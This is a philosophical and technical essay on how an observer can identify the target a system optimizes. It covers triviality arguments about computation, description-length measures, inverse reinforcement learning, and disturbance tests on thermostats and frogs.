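Jack Copeland and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected to how Putnam groups the rock's physical states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland argued in 1996 that a genuine description starts by identifying and labelling a system's physical states. The labels then stay fixed while we use the computation to work out what the system will do next. Putnam instead starts with the computation and divides the rock's history to fit it, so whoever constructs the mapping does all the computing.

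This reply applies to optimization almost unchanged, since a ranking chosen before the outcome is known is not guaranteed a high score. But a reliable clock weakens the reply in both cases. We know in advance which readings will follow which, so we can write down Chalmers's labels, or rank the radioactive lump's states, before anything happens, and the prediction will come true.

Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that the physical states grouped under one label must be similar to one another. This would exclude the warming rock, whose first and third temperatures share a label while the temperature between them has a different one. Chalmers had been sceptical of complaints about "unnatural" groupings, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could justify such complaints.

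A similarity requirement would remove some trivial targets, such as a scattered collection of states that a system happened to visit, but it could also remove ordinary ones. Petrol cars and electric cars work very differently inside, yet both belong to the target "a car that runs". They are similar in what they can do for a driver, but if that kind of similarity counts, we need to know why a driver's interests should decide the matter. The requirement doesn't help with Filan's liver either, because "more money in the account" is as ordinary a target when applied to a liver as when applied to a banker.

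### Parts with functions

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a kind of *functional mechanism*, which is a set of organized parts that each have a function, like the organs of the digestive system. A computing system's function is to process something, such as a string of digits, according to rules. A rock isn't a computing system, because its parts have no functions.

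The account also allows for mistakes in computation. Suppose a calculator malfunctions and gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. If computing is just having a certain causal structure, the calculator has correctly computed some other function. Piccinini can say that it failed to add, or at least that it didn't complete the addition properly.

Functions are similarly useful for optimization. A thermostat whose switch has stuck will keep heating a room, and a definition based only on behaviour may imply that its target is to make the room as hot as possible. If we know the thermostat's function, we can say that it is failing to hold the room at 20 degrees. The same approach gives a sensible answer about the liver, which has the function of detoxifying substances but not of earning money.

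Defining optimization in terms of functions, however, comes close to being circular. On the usual accounts, parts get their functions from designers or natural selection, which are themselves optimizers. Evolution would be an awkward case, since nobody designed it and it didn't evolve to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about computation, that a mechanistic account escapes the triviality problem only if functions don't depend on free interpretation. Functions can therefore help us decide between possible targets for a thermostat or a liver, but they don't give us an account of optimization where there are no functions.

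### States that carry too much information

Piccinini and Neal Anderson proposed a *robust mapping account* in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They explain in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* that its central requirement is *physical-computational equivalence*. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its corresponding computational state.

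Putnam's rock fails this test. If we know only that the automaton is in state A, it could be at the first, third, fifth or seventh step, but if we know that the rock is in s<sub>3</sub>, we know that it is at the third. The physical state carries more information than its label because Putnam gave four different stages of the rock's history the same label. Chalmers's clock and dial fail in the same way, since the clock reading gives the number of steps taken. An ordinary computer can pass, because many slightly different electrical states all stand for a 1 and none of them carries any further information about the computation.

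Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, describes the book's three grades of description. A *weak* description maps physical states and transitions onto computational ones. A *robust* description also satisfies the equivalence requirement. A *strong* description further requires that an agent can use the system for a computational purpose. Only the strong grade requires a possible user, so a system could robustly implement a computation without anyone having a use for it. Kersten considers the book a success but wonders whether the new account makes Piccinini's mechanistic one obsolete. Marcin Milkowski, in *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, also finds the move away from mechanisms surprising.

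This is probably the best reply to Putnam, but it doesn't work for optimization. The natural counterpart would require all states with the same rank to carry the same information about how the system will move through the ranking. Suppose a chess program wins a game and we rank positions only by whether the program has won yet. A position one move from checkmate and a position forty moves from it have the same rank, but they carry very different information about when the win will come. The program therefore fails the test. The radioactive lump passes it, because the amount of the element left is all we need to predict how much will be left later.

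The requirement works against Putnam because he has to put dissimilar states under one label. Someone who constructs a trivial ranking can give every state its own rank, so there may be no mismatch. Real targets, however, often group states with very different futures.

### One deck, fifty-two cards

Even strict accounts of implementation can allow a system to carry out several computations. Shagrir argues that the available theories, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in the weak sense that an observer can choose which of several automata to describe. Whether the system implements the chosen automaton is still an objective matter.

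Curtis-Trudel goes further in *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* and denies that unlimited pancomputationalism would make computation trivial even if it were true. He borrows Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of cards, which is both one deck and fifty-two cards, and which could arguably be given any number we liked under stranger concepts. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question of how many cards there are still has a definite answer. In *Computation in Context* (2024), he similarly argues that claims about implementation are non-trivial relative to a particular way of regarding a system.

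In a reply published with Curtis-Trudel's commentary, Anderson and Piccinini argued that each way of counting corresponds to a way of dividing a thing into parts, and that each division gives an objective number. In their view, Putnam's mappings are different because they capture nothing about the rock's physical structure. They added that a concept alone may not fix the count, since a thousand cat statues arranged in the shape of a cat also form one more cat statue.

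Curtis-Trudel's reply suits optimization better than it suits computation. It amounts to the relational reading, on which a system's optimization power is a matter of fact once we specify a frame. High scores remain rare under any ordering fixed in advance, so the choice of frame doesn't make the result trivial. But the cat statues example shows that naming a target in words, such as "a working car", may leave the states and the baseline open. Curtis-Trudel also says we should choose the description that best serves our scientific aims, so people with different aims could choose different targets for the same system.

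Other work tries to make the mapping more precise. In the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?*, Korbel, who works with David Wolpert, says that an explicit mapping between abstract computing devices and real dynamic systems lets us say what a system computes. But an explicit mapping can't settle the dispute alone, because Putnam's mapping was explicit too.

### Optimization comes in degrees

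On Chalmers's definition, a system either implements an automaton or doesn't. He notes that every system implements a trivial one-state automaton, and that this counts as implementation just as much as a laptop running a word processor does. For optimization, the corresponding trivial target is the whole state space, which always scores 0 bits, so we don't need a special rule to exclude it. Anderson and Piccinini's three grades separate better descriptions of a system from worse ones, but they don't measure how much a system computes.

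Treating optimization as a matter of degree also makes it easier to accept unimpressive optimizers. The radioactive lump scores 0 bits if the baseline already includes radioactive decay and makes the lump's final state certain, and more if it doesn't. We can agree that the lump moves up the ranking and still disagree about whether this counts as much optimization.

A measure of optimization can also penalize a complicated target by subtracting the target's description length from the score. Both are in bits, so a target made to fit an outcome can take more bits to describe than the system scores by reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal for computation by Millhouse (2019), to favour mappings for which a short program can turn the physical description into the computational one. But implementation has no score from which to subtract the length of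 that program.

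## Can simplicity pick out the real target?

Subtracting a target's description length from its score discounts contrived targets. It also suggests a way to choose a target when nobody has told us what a system is for. On this proposal, we have grounds to attribute a goal to the system if the whole description of what happens gets shorter when we include the target and how strongly the system pursues it.

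The proposal goes back to a 2008 exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson raised the triviality objection, telling Yudkowsky that any behaviour might be the optimization of some preferences. Yudkowsky replied that a Bayesian should believe a system is optimizing exactly when someone trying to send the shortest possible message would include the system's preferences. For both the Bayesian and the sender, the preferences have to predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he says that inferring an optimizer, its target and its power uses up some of the evidence, and that these conclusions should explain more of the remaining evidence than was used to infer them.

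### What a target saves

Reporting the results of 30 coin flips normally takes 30 bits, one for each flip. Suppose we first say that at least 20 flips were heads. Only about 4.9% of the possible sequences have that many heads, so we can number just those and identify the right one in about 25.7 bits. The saving of 4.3 bits is the optimization power of 20 heads when more heads is better. In general, saying that an outcome ranks at least as high as x saves OP(x) bits compared with a code based on the baseline.

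The message also has to include the ordering and how high the outcome ranks. If "more heads is better" takes 10 bits to state, one run with 20 heads doesn't save enough bits to make up for it. Ten such runs would save 43 bits, and we would only have to state the ordering once. So it matters that preferences stay stable over many observations.

Charging for description length also extends the bound for orderings fixed in advance to targets that we choose afterwards. Suppose that we fix a language before seeing the outcome, and that ordering i takes L<sub>i</sub> bits to state in it. No description may be the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. A result called Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum of 2<sup>−L<sub>i</sub></sup> over all orderings is at most 1. The baseline probability that ordering i gives L<sub>i</sub> + k bits or more is at most 2<sup>−(L<sub>i</sub>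 + k)</sup>. Adding up these probabilities gives

$$P(\text{some ordering } i \text{ gives at least } L_i + k \text{ bits}) \leq \sum_i 2^{-(L_i + k)} \leq 2^{-k}$$

An observer can therefore see the outcome, search every ordering the language can express, and still have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding one that scores 10 bits more than its length.

Subtracting the length of the target's description from the score handles the random-looking string of 30 flips. The target "exactly this string" scores 30 bits, but there are 2<sup>30</sup> strings and at most 2<sup>20</sup> descriptions of exactly 20 bits, so very few strings have a description that short. For most strings, describing the target takes about as many bits as the target scores. With 30 heads in a row, the target "more heads is better" also scores 30 bits. If describing it takes 10 bits, the net score is 20 bits, which chance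 would produce at most about once in a million sets of 30 flips.

The two-headed coin still isn't an optimizer, because describing it as one takes a longer message without improving the predictions. "The coin wants heads" predicts the same flips as "the coin always lands heads", but it adds that the coin has a preference and is powerful enough to satisfy it every time. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. He expects a target to be useful when we can interfere with a system and no longer predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, if a person walks around a room turning every coin heads up, we may not know which route she will take, but we know that the coins will all end up heads.

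A short description of the behaviour isn't enough either. *Goals and short descriptions* suggests that policies with goals stand out because they are much simpler than a typical lookup table, which lists an arbitrary action for each observation and can't be compressed. One reader replied that always choosing action A is also extremely simple, but has no obvious goal.

### Dennett's real patterns

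The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a criterion for patterns that does not depend on who is describing the data. As the website Geometry Matters summarizes it, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a *bit map*, which lists the data point by point, even if nobody can find that description. The criterion therefore avoids a possible problem with targets, since whether a target shortens a description may seem to depend on who writes the description.

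Dennett's main example, reprinted in an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys, uses six images made by one program. The program prints ten lines of alternating blocks of ten dots and ten blanks, with different amounts of noise. A full bit map of each image takes 900 bits. If noise flips each point independently, we can estimate how many bits it takes to list the errors after describing the pattern.

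| Noise | Bits needed for the errors | Bits left to describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50% noise, no pattern is left to describe. At 33%, the pattern still saves bits if we can state it in fewer than 77 bits. Ordinary compression software shows a similar decline. Geometry Matters reproduces a 65 KB checkerboard that compresses to 1 KB when clean, but to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

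Dennett thought beliefs are real in roughly the way centres of gravity are, as good abstractions. If targets are like this too, a system can have one without hitting it every time, just as an image can contain stripes even if some dots are missing. Whether it has a target also wouldn't depend on anyone noticing it. This view is closer to the relational reading of observer-relativity than to the knowledge reading.

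More than one pattern may meet the criterion, however, since several descriptions may be shorter than the bit map. According to McAllister, Dennett used *projectability* (whether a pattern continues to hold in new cases) as well as economy to separate real patterns from spurious ones. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse argues that it remains unclear how realist Dennett's account is. He proposes asking instead whether a short program can interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

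### Kosoy's formula

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a formula for inferring what an agent wants. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of a talk she gave, describes it as part of a plan for an AI system that would identify its user and help satisfy the user's preferences. In simplified notation, the probability that an agent has the utility function U is

$$\Pr[U] \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}[\,U(\pi) \geq U(\pi^*)\,]}$$

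Here K(U) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of U, the length of the shortest program that computes it. π* is the agent's actual policy, and ξ is a distribution over policies. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π* according to U.

This denominator is 2<sup>−OP</sup> if we treat policies as outcomes and ξ as the baseline. The formula therefore gives each utility function a weight of 2<sup>OP − K(U)</sup>, which doubles with each bit added to OP − K(U). Suppose one utility function takes 100 bits to state and gives the agent 150 bits of optimization power, while another takes 140 bits and gives 180. The difference is 50 bits for the first and 40 for the second, so the first is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as probable.

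The formula gives little weight to a constant utility function, because every policy does equally well by it. The function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it does is harder to exclude. It takes about as many bits to state as the agent's policy, and its score depends on the baseline ξ. If ξ gives a policy of length K a probability of 2<sup>−K</sup>, the score is about the same as the description length, so the two roughly cancel. But if ξ makes every sequence of actions equally probable, the score keeps growing as the agent acts. One commenter worried that if a person's lifetime of actions contains more bits than a description of their brain, the formula might assign them only the goal of acting exactly as that brain would. The simplicity penalty therefore works properly only with a suitable baseline.

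Kosoy had earlier used a baseline that favours simple policies to define *goal-directed intelligence*. Roughly, a policy has g bits of goal-directed intelligence if every policy that does as well takes at least g bits more to describe than the goal and the agent's prior beliefs together. A policy with a high g is therefore much harder to describe directly than through its goal. A goal contrived to copy the policy leaves g close to zero.

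### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, directly compare goal-based descriptions of a system with mechanical ones. They define a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as a system described by the function it optimizes. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to infer which better explains the system's behaviour.

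Three examples from Dennett motivate the test. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws already do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in Go, is easier to describe as wanting to win than by its huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

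Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to what is in front of it and to its last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves for each situation gives about 10<sup>14</sup> deterministic devices. Treated as an agent, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons and usually makes the best available move. The table gives the number of bits each hypothesis needs to describe the triangle's moves, converted from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues report.

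| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A difference of about 10 bits makes the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon nearly a thousand times as likely to be an agent as a device. The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon is still classified as an agent, because it would be unlikely to get there by accident. The random triangle is classified as a device with a probability of 92%, even though listing its moves takes 200 bits, fewer than either hypothesis needs. The test has no option for "neither", so it has to classify noise as one or the other.

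The result also depends on what we allow agents to do. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The device hypothesis needed 93.0 bits, an agent with a single fixed goal needed 132.9, and an agent that could occasionally switch goals needed 43.7. So whether the same moves count as a device's or an agent's depends on whether the observer includes agents that can switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of relativity and say that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

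The test has a problem if a device can be any computer program. Some programs, called planners, take a goal, calculate the best action and perform it. We can therefore describe any agent as a device by stating its goal and adding a planner. However complicated the agent's behaviour is, the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner.

This suggests that goals are useful mainly because they save computation. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for the time they take to run, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning. Their remedy is to double the length penalty on an agent's goal. This is reasonable, but the triangle's behaviour gives no reason to double the penalty rather than triple it. Kosoy also suggested a penalty on computing time, though she later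 decided that her definition could work without one.

### Goals that come with a planner

These methods assume that an agent is fairly good at achieving its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we must infer both the goal and the agent's competence. They treat a person as a pair of a reward function and a *planner* that turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation, we can fit any reward function to that policy by choosing the right planner.

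Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple pairs doesn't solve this. They use three degenerate pairs that all produce the person's actual policy.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |

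On the first, the person wants nothing. On the second, they want to do exactly what they do, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot. On the third, they always choose what they like least.

These degenerate pairs are simple because short programs can build them from any pair that produces the policy. One program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and another builds the degenerate pair from the policy. So each degenerate pair is at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair that produces the policy. Counting running time as well doesn't help, since the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy.

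We can also reverse both the planner and the reward function in any pair. The behaviour of a person who wants to be healthy and plans sensibly also fits someone who wants to be ill and plans in exactly the wrong way. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, which suggests that a reasonable explanation contains information beyond the policy. But they present this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weaker, since people could disagree about rationality even if the best account of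 it were simple.

One might reply that even a few bits can matter a great deal. If the sensible explanation were only 20 bits shorter than its rivals, a simplicity prior would make it about a million times as probable as each of them. The theorem allows this, because it only limits the gap to at most some constant, which Armstrong and Mindermann require to be intuitively low.

Another reply is to fix the planner. Kosoy's formula does this in effect, by favouring utility functions that the agent satisfies unusually well. A reward function that is always zero then scores nothing, and so does one that the agent always minimizes, because every other policy does at least as well. With a suitable baseline, the function that rewards whatever the agent does has a complexity penalty as large as its score. Kosoy presented her approach in opposition to Armstrong's claim that we can't deduce preferences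 from behaviour alone. She conjectured that any two utility functions that make the same policy highly intelligent must recommend nearly the same behaviour. A critic objected that this wouldn't identify a unique utility function. Kosoy answered that the aim was to act well according to the agent's unknown preferences, not necessarily to identify them. However, she also thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false and needed replacing.

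Armstrong and Mindermann would call the assumption of competence a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what counts as rational that we can't get from observation. They have a strong case when the question is what a person wants. Someone who repeatedly fails to give up smoking may really want to stop, but if we assume competence, we will tend to conclude that they don't.

The result is less damaging to claims about optimization. If someone wants to be ill but reliably makes himself healthy, his behaviour optimizes for health. A measure of optimization is about which outcomes a system brings about, so it is reasonable to require the system to do well at reaching the target we attribute to it. That requirement means we can't use the measure to discover a goal that the system consistently fails to achieve.

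Looking inside a system might help pick out its real target. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She wants either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and she decides to call. An algorithm for winning money would call if her cards suggest she will probably win, while one for flattering Bob would call if his confident manner suggests she will probably lose. We could learn her goal by reading the algorithm, but only if we knew what its variables stand for.

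### Simple in which language?

Description length also depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is the single symbol "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages A and B, meaning languages in which one can write every possible program, there is a constant c such that

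$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \leq c \quad \text{for every } x$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter for B in A, then run any B program in A by putting the interpreter in front of it. The reverse also works, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. c doesn't depend on x, but it can be as large as we like if we choose the languages badly.

For a small system, the constant can be larger than the score we are trying to measure. If an interpreter takes 200 bits, the theorem is no use for 30 coin flips, whose score can't exceed 30 bits. An observer who chooses the language after seeing a random string can give that string a one-bit name and claim a net score of 29 bits, which is another way of choosing the target after the fact.

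Fixing the language in advance prevents this, because the bound holds for any language chosen before the outcome. Two observers who use different languages will both rarely mistake chance for optimization. They may still disagree about which target a system has, though more evidence can settle some of these disagreements. Suppose one target's description is 200 bits longer in one language than in another, but the target saves 4.3 bits per run compared with its rival. After about 47 runs, the savings exceed the extra 200 bits.

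Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how much the choice of language can distort a simplicity-based measure. He studied Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. For any environment, Hibbard built a universal language that gives it a weight of 1/2, while the weights of all the others add up to as little as we like. This is allowed because the weights only have to add up to at most 1. In this language, the program "1" produces the favoured environment, and programs for any other environment start with a long string of zeros, followed by an ordinary program. With 21 zeros, the weights of all the other environments add up to less than a millionth.

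The same trick works for targets. We could build a universal language in which "more money in Filan's bank account" takes one bit to describe and every other target takes at least 21. If someone used this language from the start, their guarantee against chance would be valid, but it would not be a good reason to think that livers pursue money.

Giving all environments equal weight isn't a good alternative. Hibbard also proved that if we do this for all finite environments of a given size that never repeat a state, every agent gets the same score, because the past provides no information about the future. He therefore recommended describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which suit the regularities of the physical world. That seems sensible, but it justifies the language by what we already know about the world rather than by simplicity alone.

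Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) identifies a related problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes three ways in which a badly chosen universal language can make AIXI behave badly.

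With the *indifference prior*, AIXI regards all actions as equally good if it cares only about a fixed number of steps. When there are two possible actions, the language puts a string of bits in front of each program, and the string determines the steps at which the two actions swap places. The strings are all the same length and so have equal weight, which means AIXI expects the same mixture of results from every sequence of actions. With the *dogmatic prior*, AIXI follows any computable policy we choose, as long as its expected reward doesn't get too close to zero. The *Gödel prior* stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

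Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, but notes that the problem is less serious if the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from those it considers possible. Similarly, an observer trying to identify a target can perturb the system to get evidence she wouldn't otherwise have.

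Without such evidence, simplicity is least reliable for coextensive targets. The factory's cars all run and all pass inspection, so the targets "cars that run" and "cars that pass inspection" save the same number of bits, however many more such cars we watch it make. The targets differ only in how long they take to state, and changing the language can reverse which is shorter.

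## How can two targets that fit the same behaviour be told apart?

We can learn more about the car factory's target by changing its conditions than by watching it make more of the same cars. Suppose the inspectors stop checking whether the engines start. A factory whose target was to pass inspection could begin leaving out parts of the engine, while one whose target was to make cars that run would keep building complete engines.

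To separate coextensive targets, we have to find or create a state that satisfies one but not the other.

### Flies and lead pellets

A frog snaps at small dark moving things. In a pond most of these are flies, so "catch flies" and "catch small dark moving things" fit its behaviour about equally well. In a laboratory, the frog will also snap at lead pellets. We could say that it mistakes the pellets for flies, or that it succeeds in catching small dark moving things.

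Philosophers have argued about this frog because they want to know what makes a mental state be about one thing rather than another. Suppose a state of the frog's brain is about whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause it, so it must be about flies-or-pellets, and the frog never makes a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. It is serious because many philosophers think nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

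On teleological theories, the target depends on the trait's function, usually understood as the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait. Eating flies nourished the frog's ancestors and eating pellets didn't, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake. But those flies were also small, dark and moving, so the frog's evolutionary history, like its behaviour, seems to fit both "flies" and "small, dark, moving things" as the target.

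Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes two forms of the difficulty, using the example of a dragonfly hunting a mosquito. *Horizontal indeterminacy* concerns different points along a chain of causes. The dragonfly's neurons could be about the mosquito or about the pattern of light it casts on the dragonfly's eye. *Vertical indeterminacy* concerns different properties of the same thing. The neurons could be about the mosquito as a mosquito, or as something small, black or nutritious.

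Three philosophers give different answers:

- **Fred Dretske** relied on learning. If an animal can detect something by sight, sound and smell, and can learn new cues for it, there is no fixed list of stimuli for its brain state to be about. The state is more plausibly about the thing itself. This is little help with a frog that has only one way of detecting flies.
- **Ruth Millikan** looks at the part of the animal that uses the signal. The frog's stomach needs food, not a dark spot on the retina, so the signal is about food. Artiga agrees that this excludes the pattern of light. He argues that it doesn't decide between "nutritious", "not poisonous" and "small enough", because each of these properties helps to explain why catching the prey was useful.
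- **Karen Neander** looks at what the visual system is able to detect, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet may have nothing wrong with its eyesight.

Artiga objects to the reply that the signal is about all of these things at once, because a theory shouldn't avoid indeterminacy by giving implausible answers. He borrows Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday", which would be determinate but wrong.

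We can ask what the frog optimizes without settling what its brain state is about. Suppose we put it in a tank with equal numbers of flies and pellets, all moving, and 10 of its 20 catches are flies. All 20 catches were small dark moving things, but 10 flies is what we would expect if it chose among those things at random. The frog's behaviour is therefore directed at small dark moving things, and it catches mostly flies only where most of those things are flies.

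The answer may be different for a population of frogs. If a pond contained pellets for many generations, frogs that could tell them from flies would presumably leave more offspring, and the population would catch fewer pellets over time. So Millikan's "food" may be a better target for the population over thousands of years, while Neander's "small, dark and moving" may be a better one for a single frog over an afternoon.

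### Disturbing a thermostat

The control theorist William Powers turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. His *test for the controlled variable* looks for a quantity that a system keeps steady against outside influences:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if the system didn't control it.
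3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the actual change with the predicted one. If they are about the same, reject the guess. If the actual change is much smaller, check that the system's own actions made the difference, and that they stop doing so if the system can no longer sense the variable.
5. Repeat the test with other disturbances and rival variables.

A thermostat seems to keep the air in a room at 20 degrees. Its sensor is normally at the same temperature as the air, so the targets "air at 20 degrees" and "sensor at 20 degrees" are met at the same times. If every 100 watts of heating keeps the air one degree warmer than outdoors, the heater has to run at 1,500 watts when it is 5 degrees outdoors.

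We can try two disturbances. First, the outdoor temperature falls from 5 degrees to −5. Then, after it has returned to 5 degrees, a small lamp warms the sensor by 5 degrees but barely affects the rest of the room. The "no control" column shows what would happen if the heater stayed at 1,500 watts.

| Disturbance | Variable | No control | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder weather | Air | 10° | 20° |
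| Colder weather | Sensor | 10° | 20° |
| Lamp beside the sensor | Air | 20° | 15° |
| Lamp beside the sensor | Sensor | 25° | 20° |

The cold weather doesn't separate the two targets, because the heater's output rises to 2,500 watts and protects both the air temperature and the sensor temperature. The lamp separates them because the heater's output falls to 1,000 watts, which keeps the sensor at 20 degrees but lets the air cool to 15. The air would have stayed at 20 if the thermostat had done nothing, so this thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor.

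We could also alter the wiring so that the thermostat's circuit registers 3 degrees more than the sensor's temperature. Without the lamp, the air and the sensor would both settle at 17 degrees while the circuit registered 20. The test now supports the reading in the circuit, rather than the temperature of the sensor, as the target. This is horizontal indeterminacy again. If we allow disturbances anywhere in the chain of causes, the test will tend to pick the last variable before the system acts. Powers would have welcomed this result, since he believed that organisms control their perceptions.

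People who buy thermostats care about the air, however, and few of them put lamps beside the sensor or tamper with the wiring. "Air at 20 degrees" is a good target relative to the disturbances in an ordinary house. A thermostat that had three sensors in different parts of the room and acted on the middle reading would fit that description better, because it would keep the air at 20 degrees even with a lamp beside one sensor. This is a real difference between the two thermostats, even though they behave identically until someone turns on the lamp.

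### What choices reveal about rewards

The thermostat controls one variable, but many systems trade off several. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study how much of a reward function they can infer from such a system's choices. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, and so do many others.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which replaces a reward function R with

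$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s' is the next state. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step it is delayed, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a bakery and 0 everywhere else. A woman with this extra reward gains 9 when she enters the bakery and loses 10 when she leaves. If she leaves at the next step, the discounted loss is 9, which cancels the gain. If she never leaves, she loses 1 at every later step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. However long she stays, the extra reward makes no difference to her total, so we can't detect it from what she does.

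Potential shaping changes the total reward of every plan from a given starting point by the same amount, so it doesn't change how her plans rank. It therefore doesn't affect a measure of optimization that scores whole policies. But if we used the rewards to rank individual steps, entering the bakery could rank as one of her most important steps.

Chance is another source of ambiguity. One reward function might give 10 for heads and 0 for tails, while another gives 5 either way. If the coin is fair, an agent that maximizes expected reward will value the toss at 5 under both. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the toss is worth 9 under the first function and still 5 under the second, so an agent offered a sure 7 instead would refuse it under the first and take it under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the next state in this way, we may learn almost nothing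 from data in one environment about the rewards that matter wherever the probabilities have changed.

A perfect agent reveals less about its rewards than one that makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. The perfect agent always takes the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, but we can infer from the other agent's mistakes how close the options are. For agents that make such mistakes, Skalse and colleagues find that the only ambiguities left in the rewards are potential shaping and the ambiguity from chance. For a perfect agent, we can also change the rewards in any other way that leaves the same actions best in every state.

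### Changing the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. They distinguish two reasons why we may fail to identify a reward. *Representational unidentifiability* would remain after any experiment. It covers constant rewards, as well as rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant added to every reward. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises because we haven't yet tried an environment in which the rival rewards lead to different behaviour.

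Their example is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of its routes. Moving the walls can reveal that y matters too. In one arrangement, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, from which we can also infer something about how much each square is worth to it.

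If the observer can create any environment with the same states, a few experiments are enough to tell the targets apart. Amin and Singh first let the agent choose between pairs of states. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. They find the worst state in the same way. For every other state, they then let the agent choose between staying there and gambling between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent shows where the state lies between the two. With 100 states, this takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 10 to place all the others to within a thousandth of the range.

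Real experimenters can't usually move an agent to any state they like. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the observer could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even in the best results from a single maze, the estimated reward of some square was off by more than 5 on average, half the largest reward.

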